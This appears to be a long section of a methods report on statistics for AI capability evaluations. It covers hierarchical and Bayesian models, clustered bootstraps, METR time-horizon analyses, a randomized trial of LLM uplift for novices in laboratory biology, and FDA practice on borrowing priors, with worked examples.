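Stability across samples is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. An analyst who always reported an effect of zero would produce perfectly stable estimates, whatever the true effect. Shrinkage has a similar effect on stability. Dividing every raw estimate by four would make the estimates vary a quarter as much from sample to sample, but their average would also be only a quarter of the true effect.

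Still, the result probably reflects more than shrinkage. A prior shrinks estimates more when samples are small, so strong shrinkage of large true effects would have made the estimates change as the data grew, and that change would have counted as sensitivity in the study. Strong shrinkage would go unnoticed, however, if the true effects were small or if the prior dominated even the larger samples.

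The cluster bootstrap's instability may also be less of a fault than it seems. A bootstrap normally keeps the raw average as its estimate, and a raw average from a few attempts varies because it contains little information. The important question is then whether the interval is wide enough to allow for this variation, which can't be determined by comparing point estimates.

The paper also reports that methods that ignore the grouping give biased estimates. Nobody knows an AI model's true success rate on a real benchmark, so bias has to be measured against a chosen target. In AISI's first example, the correct estimate is 78% if the target is the average question and 65.5% if it is the average domain.

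A better test of accuracy is to hide most of the data and predict the hidden part from the rest. Tironi and colleagues did this and found that pooling made the predictions more accurate when runs were scarce.

### NIST's mixed models

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is the NIST publication that introduced the distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy. It used both real results and simulated data, which have known answers and so are useful for checking bias. It found that mixed models gave correct estimates of generalized accuracy, with less uncertainty than methods based on averages, provided that the mixed model is well specified.

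NIST analyzed real results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The simple average had the widest intervals, a method that used repeated trials of each question had narrower ones, and the mixed model had the narrowest. NIST considers the simple average valid for this purpose, so the mixed model is an option for gaining precision by making more assumptions. For benchmark accuracy, NIST found the simple average's intervals too wide, whereas AISI's complaint was that intervals were too narrow.

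NIST reports confidence intervals and mentions no priors in its summary, which suggests that it fitted its statistical models by classical methods. Analysts can also fit the same equations by Bayesian methods, and with 22 AI models they would probably get similar answers. The study is therefore good evidence for using hierarchical structure, but not for using Bayesian priors.

NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the AI models found the questions. Questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had nearly the same median estimated difficulty. Chemistry questions, however, were harder than physics or biology questions. On this benchmark, an evaluator who pooled questions by the writers' difficulty labels would have learned very little from the grouping, and grouping by subject would have worked better.

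Mixed models can also help evaluators decide how to divide a budget between more questions and repeated attempts at the same ones. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables and the other about whether arguments are valid. Scores varied more from question to question on the table task, so adding questions would help more there. The language models were less consistent across attempts at the same question on the argument task, so repeated attempts would be more useful there.

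### Standard errors and bootstraps at their best

Clustered standard errors are the simplest way to allow for groups. If every task has the same number of attempts, the evaluator calculates a success rate for each task, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. Repeated attempts at one task then no longer count as independent evidence about other tasks.

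The simple method works well in the earlier example of 45 software problems, each of which the AI model solved always or never. The standard error is 7.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 32% to 61%, almost the same as the Bayesian interval. A normal approximation also gives about the same probability of exceeding the threshold. The simple method needs no prior or sampling software, and a sceptical outsider can check it with a calculator.

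Bootstraps can handle more complicated groupings. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes one for agents that operate software applications. This bootstrap resamples scenarios within each application, then environment settings within each scenario, and then individual runs. According to the paper, resampling only the runs greatly understates the uncertainty because it misses differences between scenarios. In the example of the 45 problems, resampling only the runs within each problem would give an interval of zero width.

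Both methods do badly when there are few tasks. With five tasks, a 95% interval should extend 2.8 standard errors either side of the estimate, rather than the usual 2 or so, and a basic bootstrap also underestimates the standard error by about 11%. If an AI model fails every attempt at ten tasks, both methods give an interval from 0% to 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* advises against using the central limit theorem, the large-sample result that such standard errors rely on.

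Methods without priors can also solve this problem. If each of the ten tasks counts as a single observation, a uniform prior gives an interval from about 0% to 28%, and the standard exact interval from classical statistics runs from 0% to 31%. Evaluators need a Bayesian model more when the groups are uneven or overlap, or when they want to use outside information.

Some statisticians also object that simple formulas are too narrow. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on statistical methods, calls the large-sample standard errors for evaluations in a 2024 Anthropic paper "not wrong statistically", but points out that generalized linear models have existed for half a century and can handle nearly all variations of the problem. This argument also supports classical mixed models like those NIST appears to have used.

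Longjohn and colleagues compared a bootstrap with a Bayesian hierarchical model on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which has 19 image-classification tasks. They did not have the individual answers, so they simulated answers that matched the published accuracies. Both methods gave an estimated difference of 0.3 points between the top two AI models, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.8 for the bootstrap and from −0.3 to 0.9 for the Bayesian model. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of method, because rescaling each task's scores to a common range before averaging put the second-ranked AI model ahead by 1.1 points.

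Their simulated example, in which the bootstrap misses a real difference, is limited evidence against the bootstrap. The true difference in average accuracy was 0.8 points, and the bootstrap interval ran from −1.0 to 5.9 points in favour of the better AI model. The interval contained the true difference but also included zero, so the result was inconclusive. It leads to a wrong answer only if the analyst treats an interval that includes zero as proof of no difference. The example also uses a single invented data set, so it doesn't show how often either method would err.

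### An accidental prior in METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, summarizes AI progress with time horizons. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to complete software tasks that the AI model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. For each AI model, METR fits a curve in which the logit of the success rate falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. It calculates intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap that draws families, then tasks, then attempts.

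METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how an unintended prior affected METR's estimates. Until March 2026, the software included a penalty on steep curves that is mathematically equivalent to a normal prior on the slope, centred on zero, where task length has no effect on the chance of success. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The strongest models' time horizons are close to the longest task lengths in the suite, so there are fewer long tasks to determine their curves and the assumptions matter more.

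Other modelling choices mattered at least as much for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest AI model at the time, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Across reasonable alternative curves, its 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% time horizon by a factor of 2. In one test, METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve was steeper without those failures. If a developer had set a threshold of ten hours, better performance on short tasks would have moved the model below it.

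Evaluators can test for this behaviour before the run by simulating results, changing some failures to successes and checking that the estimate doesn't fall. A statistical model that fails this check is a bad choice for a threshold decision, even if it fits past data well.

METR also tested how strongly to pool the slopes of different AI models. It left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted the curves and predicted the held-out results. Predictions kept improving as METR pulled the slopes closer to their average and were best when every AI model had the same slope, so complete pooling beat partial pooling for the slopes. The choice of tasks remained the largest source of uncertainty, and METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

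### Two Bayesian models that disagree

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 26 AI models with a hierarchical model. Their model includes effects for tasks and task families, a beta-binomial likelihood and a flexible curve relating task difficulty to the time humans take. It predicted results for task families left out of the fitting better than METR's equal-slope model on all twelve measures of accuracy.

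The beta-binomial likelihood allows for repeated runs at a task agreeing more often than independent runs would, a pattern AISI also saw on GAIA. Under METR's equal-slope model, if runs were independent, all runs would agree in about 60% of the combinations of AI model and task, but they agreed in 83%. This second set of tasks supports AISI's advice to use a beta-binomial model for agentic tasks.

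Nguyen and Fithian fitted their model by maximum likelihood, without priors on its parameters. They also tested a simpler version with the flexible curve but no task or family effects. It too beat the equal-slope model on all twelve measures, so the hierarchical part of the model can't account for all of the improvement. Much of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new curve is nearly flat for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, so a straight line fits badly there.

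Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, analysed METR's data with a Bayesian item response model. The model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an 80% time horizon can refer either to a task of typical difficulty or to a randomly chosen task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR had reported about 15 minutes.

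Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, had also built a Bayesian model of time horizons and agreed with Moss that the random task is the right one to use. But Barry's 80% time horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were far below METR's. A commenter from METR compared the estimates for the newest AI model in Moss's analysis, which were 5 minutes from Moss and 42 minutes from METR.

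Barry's best guess at the reason was the treatment of tasks that nobody had completed under timed conditions. METR estimates the human time for those tasks, and its estimates are often wrong by a factor of three or more. Moss used a single standard deviation for the spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length, so errors in the estimated times made the tasks look more varied in difficulty than they were. Barry modelled tasks with estimated times separately from tasks with measured times, and based the time horizons only on the latter.

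Both analyses used Bayesian hierarchical models and largely the same data, yet their results differ by roughly a factor of ten. A plan that specified only "a Bayesian hierarchical model" would permit either analysis, so a plan also has to specify how the model treats uncertain measurements of the tasks and which tasks to include.

### Trends that fit the same data

Moss fitted four trend shapes to the growth in ability. All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed considerably. A linear trend in ability, which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, reaches a time horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, with 95% probability. An accelerating quadratic trend reaches it between July 2028 and March 2032. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about which shape is correct.

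Moss also tried a trend that becomes infinite on a particular date. The posterior for that date hardly differed from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. Moss did not test how sensitive the main results were to the priors, expecting the large data set to make the priors unimportant.

Korenblit replied by fitting another trend, with a single bend in early 2024 and much faster growth afterwards. A method that weights statistical models based on their predictions gave 64% of the weight to the bent trend and 36% to the straight line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". A developer using a trend model to borrow information from earlier versions would also have to choose between a straight and a bent trend, with data from far fewer AI models.

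### Agreement with outside benchmarks

The analyses of METR's data test predictions on tasks from the same suite. Hardy and colleagues, by contrast, fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model to nine agent benchmarks and compared its ranking of AI models with rankings on four benchmarks left out of the fit. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.79 for the hierarchical model and 0.46 for a plain average of benchmark scores.

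This is some of the best evidence that pooling improves accuracy as well as stability, but it comes from few AI models. Three of the four outside benchmarks shared only six or seven models with the original nine benchmarks. The fourth, SWE-bench Verified, shared 20, and its figures were 0.77 and 0.57, with overlapping intervals.

A plain average is also a weak baseline on these data, because only 9 of the 54 AI models had results on all nine benchmarks, and an AI model tested mainly on hard benchmarks would get a low average. A simple correction, such as subtracting each benchmark's mean score first, might close part of the gap without any priors. The test also concerns rankings, and a good ranking does not show whether an AI model is above a fixed threshold.

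Hardy and colleagues used the fitted model to plan cheaper evaluations. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. They estimated that about 14 tasks per benchmark could achieve a reliability of about 0.71 at a cost of $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for running all nine benchmarks in full. These reliabilities are projections from the statistical model, but the researchers also checked them by repeatedly selecting subsets of the tasks.

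Their results also show that a few groups give little information about the variation between them. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the estimated agreement between scaffolds on the ranking of AI models was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

### Models chosen after the results

Several of these studies chose their statistical model after seeing the data. AISI chose the beta-binomial model after looking at the raw GAIA results. Nguyen and Fithian, Moss, and Korenblit all analysed results METR had already published. METR tried about a dozen curves on its own data to see how much the choice mattered.

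This is reasonable for exploratory work, and both METR and Nguyen and Fithian reduced the risk of overfitting by testing their models on held-out task families. But those tests don't replace a pre-specified plan, because the researchers still saw every candidate model's scores before choosing one. Anyone with a stake in Opus 4.6's time horizon could have found a defensible curve that raised or lowered it.

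*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) shows how adding a hierarchical model to resolve doubts can change a conclusion. The paper examined a possible bias in nine sets of conditions. Separate analyses found a negligible effect in six and were inconclusive for the other three. The researchers then pooled all nine, partly to address multiple comparisons, and the effect in the remaining three became negligible too. They defend this result because those three had noisier data and could borrow strength from the rest. That is right if the nine cases are exchangeable. If the three were inconclusive because the bias really was larger there, pooling would have hidden it, and the prior for the average effect, which was centred on zero, would have contributed.

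Evaluators can use old data to choose a statistical model and still fix their analysis in advance. For example, an evaluator could compare candidate models on the results of 26 AI models on METR's suite, publish the best candidate with its priors and code, and apply it unchanged to the next AI model. With this approach, evaluators would have found the all-or-nothing pattern on GAIA, because earlier AI models would have shown it too, but they would have missed METR's accidental penalty, which had its largest effect on AI models stronger than any before them. The plan therefore needs a procedure for correcting errors found after the run, and should require the evaluator to publish results with and without the correction.

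## A randomized trial that used a hierarchical model after the fact

None of the benchmark analyses had a registered plan, so their hierarchical results can't be compared with those of a planned analysis. That comparison is possible for one large experiment with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to large language models (LLMs) helps novices do laboratory biology. They registered a simple significance test as their main analysis, then added a Bayesian hierarchical model after seeing the results.

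### The trial and its registration

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks: pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA measurement. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed the "core sequence" of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

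The team registered the trial before the participants began. It registered the statistical analysis plan after the start but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had used LLMs. By then few participants were succeeding, and the test named in the original registration relies on a large-sample approximation, so the team replaced it in the plan with Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts.

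The team also changed some of the criteria for success. After the study ended but before unblinding, it cut the yield required for virus production to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little starting material. This change was fairly safe because the comparison was blinded, so the team could not tell which group would benefit. An evaluator who compares one AI model's success rate with a fixed threshold lacks this protection, because they know which way relaxing a criterion after the run will move the verdict.

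### The pre-registered result

| Task | With LLMs (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |
| Core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |

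The risk ratio is the success rate with LLMs divided by the rate without them. For the core sequence, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The registered one-sided test, in which only a higher rate with LLMs could count as evidence of an effect, gave P = 0.759.

That result is weak evidence that LLMs made no difference. The team had chosen the sample size to give the trial a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, but the rate without LLMs was only about a third of what the team had assumed. Given the observed rate, the team calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

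No single task showed a significant difference either, although cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, P for cell culture was 0.025. The plan had named the full group as the primary one, so the team could not make the smaller P value its main finding without visibly departing from the plan.

### The hierarchical model

Only nine people completed the core sequence, which is too few to estimate an effect with any precision. Across all five tasks, however, there were 279 successes in 765 combinations of participant and task. Hong and colleagues added the hierarchical model to use this larger set of results. A model of the kind they describe can be written as

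logit(p_ij) = α_j + β_j x_i + u_i

Here p_ij is the probability that participant i succeeds at task j, and x_i is 1 for participants with LLM access and 0 for the others. The parameter α_j is the ease of task j, β_j is the effect of LLM access on that task, and u_i is the participant's skill. The model draws every β_j from one distribution and every u_i from another.

The team fitted four versions of the model, with or without participant skill and with or without pooling across tasks. It chose among them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict each result from all the others, with higher scores indicating better predictions.

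| Statistical model | Score |
|---|---|
| Participant skill, tasks pooled | −309.0 |
| Participant skill, tasks separate | −310.8 |
| No participant skill, tasks pooled | −362.7 |
| No participant skill, tasks separate | −364.9 |

Including participant skill improved the cross-validation score by more than 50 points, whereas pooling the tasks improved it by about 2. This was a strong reason to model differences between people but hardly any reason to pool the tasks. Cross-validation also didn't test predictions for a new task, because the model could still learn about each task from the other participants. Leaving out one whole task at a time would test this directly, but with only five tasks, the result would be rather uninformative.

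The methods section describes the priors only as "weakly informative" and meant to keep the parameters within a reasonable range. Readers have to look for the actual distributions in the published code. With five tasks, the prior on the standard deviation of the β_j could matter a good deal. A rough calculation from the counts above suggests that the observed effects differ by less than sampling error alone would usually produce. The data are therefore compatible with no variation between tasks, but they do little to limit how large the variation might be.

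As a sensitivity analysis, the team compared the estimates from all four models. The pooled estimates were broadly similar, but the estimates for individual tasks differed. The team varied the structure of the model but not the priors, so the comparison does not show how much the priors affected the estimates.

For the core sequence, the chosen model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that LLMs helped. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind with new participants, it estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that LLMs would help.

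### Why the two analyses point in different directions

In the registered analysis, slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with LLMs than without them, while the hierarchical model estimates that LLMs raised completion by about a third. The two results are compatible because each estimate lies well inside the other's interval. Two more completions would have put the LLM group ahead in the registered analysis.

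The core outcome also does not count partial success, so a participant who managed cell culture and virus production but failed at cloning is scored the same as one who completed none of the tasks. The hierarchical model uses those partial successes, and the LLM group had more of them. The hierarchical model also pulls the slightly negative estimate for cloning towards the positive estimates for the other tasks.

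*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, attributes the difference partly to the small number of completions. It describes the chance of completing the sequence as the product of the chances of succeeding at each task, which would hold only if success at one task were unrelated to success at another. Multiplying the observed rates predicts two or three completions in the whole trial, but there were nine. Some participants were evidently good at everything, and nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. This dependence between tasks probably explains why adding participant skill to the model improved its predictions so much.

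The choice between Bayesian and classical statistics explains little of the disagreement. A Bayesian analysis of the core outcome alone, with a uniform prior on each group's completion rate, gives only about a 36% probability that LLMs helped. The increase to 78% comes from the other results and from assuming that LLMs have similar effects on different tasks.

That assumption may not hold for cloning. In the transcripts, LLMs often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for that task. If LLMs are less useful for cloning, pooling overstates their effect on the core sequence. But the LLM group was ahead at every recorded step of cloning except the last, so its lower final success rate may have been bad luck.

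### What a rule on twofold uplift would have concluded

Suppose a developer had committed before the trial to act if the probability of more than twofold uplift exceeded some cut-off c. Twofold is a natural choice because Anthropic used it in its virology trial and Hong and colleagues had planned for an effect of about that size. Their paper does not report this probability, but the published results allow a rough calculation.

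| Analysis | Probability that LLMs help at all | Probability of more than twofold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence alone, uniform priors | 36% | 7% |
| Hierarchical model, core sequence | 78% | about 7%* |
| Hierarchical model, new task | 86% | roughly 9% to 13%* |

*This calculation assumes that the posterior for the risk ratio is approximately normal on the log scale. That assumption closely reproduces the published probabilities of a positive effect.

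Pooling doubled the probability that LLMs help with the core sequence but left the probability of twofold uplift about the same. It raised the lower end of the interval from 0.24 to 0.69 but lowered the upper end only from 2.62 to 2.35. A developer would have learned much more from the hierarchical model about whether LLMs help at all, but very little about whether a large effect on the core sequence could be ruled out.

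The decision would then have depended on c. At 50%, the developer would not have acted under any of the three analyses, and at 1%, it would have acted under all three. At 9.1%, which treats a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, it would not have acted based on the core sequence but might well have acted based on the estimate for a new task.

With c at 1%, the trial would have had little chance of ruling out twofold uplift. With uniform priors and five completions in the group without LLMs, the probability of twofold uplift falls below 1% only if at most one person in the LLM group completes the sequence. If LLMs had no effect and the true completion rate were 6.6% in both groups, the LLM group would have that few completions about 3% of the time. A simulation before the trial would have revealed this problem only if its design prior had allowed for completion rates far below those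 the team expected.

A rule about a new task would also have needed to define uplift more carefully. More than half of the participants succeeded at cell culture without LLMs, so no AI model could have doubled that rate. The risk ratio for a "typical" task therefore depends on how hard that task is, and adding easy tasks to the study would lower it. A plan could avoid this by setting the threshold as an odds ratio or a difference in percentage points for tasks of a stated difficulty.

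The team could probably have pre-specified the hierarchical model. It knew that completions were rare when it finalized the analysis plan, because it changed the significance test for that reason. It could have added the hierarchical model and its priors then, and tested the model on simulated results. Hong and colleagues clearly label the model as post hoc, but they use its upper limit of about 2.6 in their discussion as evidence that the average uplift is probably modest. Active Site gives the model's range of 0.69 to 2.4 as its best estimate without mentioning that the analysis was post hoc. Readers may mistake this exploratory interval for the trial's planned result.

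### A prior built from expert forecasts

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecasts for the core sequence were 12% completion without LLMs and 27% with them.

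An evaluator who had turned these medians into a prior would have faced a prior-data conflict. If the prior for the LLM group had a mean of 27% and carried as much weight as 20 participants, the probability of four or fewer completions would have been about 0.8%. If it carried as much weight as 75 participants, about the size of the group, the probability would have been about 1 in 6,000.

The next table shows how such priors would have affected the rule on twofold uplift. It uses only the core sequence and a separate beta prior for each group.

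| Prior | Probability of more than twofold uplift before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 7% |
| Forecasts, worth 20 participants per group | 60% | 17% |
| Forecasts, worth 75 participants per group | 65% | 33% |

With c at 9.1%, the developer would have acted under either forecast prior but not under the uniform one. The forecasts would have made the developer more cautious in this case, but expert priors don't reliably have that effect. Parry and colleagues note that LLMs' benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expected, and a prior based on such forecasts could make a developer too slow to act.

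The choice of experts also matters, and which group is most accurate depends on what the rule measures. The superforecasters came closest to the actual completion rates, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists were furthest away, at 30% and 40%. But the virologists' medians imply an uplift of 1.33, almost exactly the hierarchical model's estimate, while the superforecasters' imply a twofold uplift. A ratio of medians is a crude summary, and 17 virologists are a small sample. Still, choosing experts for their accuracy on completion rates would not necessarily have produced the best prior for the ratio.

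A team repeating the trial could fix the hierarchical model in advance and set its priors using the first trial's data on completion without LLMs and on how much participants differ in skill. The team would also have predictions from the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the results. Their median for the LLM group in a hypothetical 2026 trial was 7%. METR (2026), a post by a member of the trial team, proposes running such trials about twice a year and urges developers to consider beforehand which results should trigger safeguards. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

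### Uplift on computer-based tasks

A separate team at Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found a much larger effect when novices worked on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with or without LLMs. Access to LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

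Zhang and colleagues used hierarchical models for at least part of their analysis, fitting mixed models with effects for participants and for questions within each benchmark. These models compared how participants wrote and worked, including the length of their answers and the confidence they expressed. For yes-or-no measures, they fitted the models with an approximate Bayesian method. They also listed simpler methods to use if a fit failed, but they do not mention registering an analysis plan.

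The paper does not state which statistical model produced the odds ratio of 4.16. Ten people, who alternated between working with and without LLMs, supplied most of the answers. If the analysis treated those answers as independent, the odds ratio's interval is too narrow.

Both studies tested novices with some of the same LLMs from mid-2025, but accuracy on the computer-based tasks rose by more than the upper end of the interval that Hong and colleagues gave for a new task. Their prediction applies only to laboratory tasks like the five in the trial. An evaluator who extended it to computer-based biology would have badly underestimated the uplift.

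## What drug regulators require of a prior

Hong and colleagues could choose the priors for their hierarchical model without asking anyone, but a drug company seeking approval with a Bayesian analysis has to write the prior into the trial protocol and defend it to the FDA, preferably before the trial starts. The FDA's files are therefore probably the fullest record of an outside body examining priors.

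The FDA set out its expectations in draft guidance in January 2026 and opened a docket for public comments on January 12. The guidance binds neither companies nor the agency. The FDA's short summary of it, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), was still marked "draft" in May.

### What a company has to justify

The FDA wants the protocol to give the prior in full, including its parameters, the assumptions behind it and the evidence for them. If the decision depends on a quantity calculated from several parameters, the company should also describe the prior that its choices imply for that quantity. Similarly, in a capability evaluation, the priors on an AI model's ability, the difficulty levels and σ together imply a prior on the average success rate. An analyst who never calculates that prior may not notice that it favours one verdict.

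A prior that borrows from earlier studies needs more justification. The company should set its criteria for including studies before searching for them, then list every source it used or excluded, with reasons. It has to consider evidence against the drug's effectiveness as well as evidence for it. Otherwise it could build a favorable prior from genuine data by choosing only its most successful trials. The FDA also prefers data on individual patients to published averages, because reviewers can then check how closely the earlier patients resemble the new ones.

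The company also has to explain why it needs to borrow, including whether a trial without borrowing would be feasible. Most proposals so far have concerned children or rare diseases. For two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, supporting analyses of trials in children borrowed from adult results. FDA reviewers accepted the adult data because the underlying biology of type 2 diabetes is similar in children and adults, even though the disease progresses differently. In a proposed trial for children with multiple sclerosis, the designers modelled how relapse rates vary with age instead of using the adult rates unchanged.

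The FDA notes that it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results the trial will borrow. A company that knows those results can work out which discount would give the answer it wants. If the company wants experts to help decide how much to borrow, it should consult the agency first and set the procedure for questioning the experts in advance.

The company then has to show how much the prior matters. The FDA suggests reporting the treatment effect the prior alone predicts, along with the prior effective sample size across the range of plausible results. If the amount of borrowing depends on the data, the company should recalculate that amount after the trial. It should also plan sensitivity analyses with other reasonable priors, and its final report should give the posterior under several degrees of borrowing.

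Companies that use simulations to find a trial design's error rates should submit the code and the scenarios they tested. If the design is complex, they should also compare its results with those of simpler designs. They should send all of this to the FDA while they are still designing the trial, so that reviewers can respond before it begins. The agency advises companies to allow time to reach agreement with it on a prior.

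### A phase 3 trial that borrowed from phase 2

Rebyota's approval, which predates the draft guidance, shows how such a review works. Rebyota is a suspension of gut microbes from donated stool, given as an enema to prevent infections with the bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* from returning after antibiotics. Its developer, Rebiotix, had planned two placebo-controlled phase 3 trials of about 300 patients each.

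Recruitment was slow because, according to the FDA's briefing document (2022), the agency had decided in 2013 to tolerate unapproved stool transplants, so patients could get a similar treatment outside the trial. The FDA and Rebiotix agreed to replace the two trials with one that would borrow from a completed phase 2 trial. The FDA writes that the company proposed this change, while Rebiotix writes that the FDA recommended it.

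The FDA accepted the two trials as "generally exchangeable". Both were randomized and blinded, and they tested the same product at the same dose in similar patients. Because the trials were not identical, the FDA wanted the amount of borrowing to depend on how closely their results agreed.

Khanna, Assi and colleagues (2022) describe the statistical model in *RBX2660 for the Prevention of Recurrent Clostridioides difficile Infection*, which uses Rebyota's earlier name. The model is hierarchical, with the two trials as its groups. On the log-odds scale, the trials' placebo success rates come from one common distribution and their treatment effects from another. The priors for the centres of these distributions favoured a placebo success rate near 50% and a treatment effect of zero, which the researchers call conservative.

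Two further priors applied to the between-trial standard deviations, which set the discount. With only two trials, these priors largely determined how much the model would borrow. Khanna and colleagues reported that at the first interim analysis, with 104 patients on Rebyota and 56 on placebo, the model could add the equivalent of 0 to 86 patients to the treatment group. It would add the most if the new results resembled the old ones.

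The decision rule used the posterior probability that Rebyota was better than placebo. A probability above 99.93% would count as strongly as two successful trials, and one above 97.5% would count as a single successful trial. In a trial without borrowing, these cut-offs correspond to false-positive rates of 0.125% and 2.5%. Rebiotix originally set the cut-offs at 99.94% and 97.7%, then adjusted them at the end according to the timing of the two interim analyses, without using the patients' outcomes.

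| Analysis | Success with placebo | Success with Rebyota | Difference in points | Probability that Rebyota is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 trial alone | 62.4% | 71.2% | 8.8 | about 92%* |
| Hierarchical model as planned | 58.1% | 70.4% | 12.3 | 98.6% |
| Hierarchical model with the FDA's changes | 57.5% | 70.6% | 13.1 | 99.1% |
| Both trials added together | 56.2% | 69.9% | 13.7 | about 99.4%* |

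*Calculated from the published counts with flat priors.

The phase 3 trial would have failed a conventional test without borrowing (P = 0.150). It passed the lower cut-off with borrowing, but not the higher one. Even if every phase 2 patient had counted as a phase 3 patient, the probability would have stayed below 99.93%.

Borrowing the phase 2 data increased the estimated difference between Rebyota and placebo because it lowered the estimated placebo success rate by about five points, towards the 44% seen in phase 2. The estimated success rate with Rebyota also fell slightly, from 71.2% in phase 3 alone to 70.6%.

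The phase 2 placebo group may not have been a good guide. Its success rate was 18 points below that of the phase 3 placebo group, a gap of about two standard errors. Phase 2 had generally required at least two earlier recurrences, while phase 3 required only one, so the phase 2 patients may have been more likely to relapse whatever they received. The model was supposed to borrow less when the trials' results differed, yet its estimates were close to those from adding the two trials together. The phase 2 placebo group had only about 40 patients, so an 18-point gap did not reduce the borrowing much.

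### What the reviewers questioned

The FDA's reviewers concentrated on whether the two trials were comparable. The trials had different rules for which patients to include in the analysis and worded the definition of success differently. Phase 2 also followed patients for nine weeks after the first dose instead of eight. The FDA asked Rebiotix to apply the phase 3 definitions to the phase 2 data and repeat the analysis, which raised the probability of superiority from 98.6% to 99.1%. It also asked for a version that adjusted for each patient's number of earlier infections, the most obvious difference between the two groups.

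The FDA requested these changes after Rebiotix had run the planned analysis. They would look suspicious if the company had made them alone. The FDA's official account of the decision, *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Wang, 2022), reports both versions of the analysis and notes that the changes did not affect which cut-offs the result met.

Adewuni and Gao (2022), in *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety*, also gave the advisory committee a 97.8% probability that the benefit exceeded two percentage points, a 93.0% probability that it exceeded five and a 71.5% probability that it exceeded ten. If the plan had required a benefit of at least five points, Rebyota would have missed even the lower cut-off.

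The borrowed data also contained an error. Rebiotix had designed the analysis with preliminary phase 2 data that left out six patients who had joined the trial but never received a dose. The company later found the mistake but kept the preliminary data in its primary analysis, because the plan specified them, and added a sensitivity analysis with the corrected data. Both analyses led to the same conclusion.

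A more serious weakness was that preliminary phase 2 results were already available when Rebiotix added borrowing to the phase 3 plan, as the company acknowledges. In those results, one dose of Rebyota had outperformed placebo by about 14 points, although the difference was not statistically significant. If phase 2 had gone badly, the company would have had little reason to borrow from it. A prior used only because the earlier results were good will tend to overstate the effect, even if the analyst discounts it carefully.

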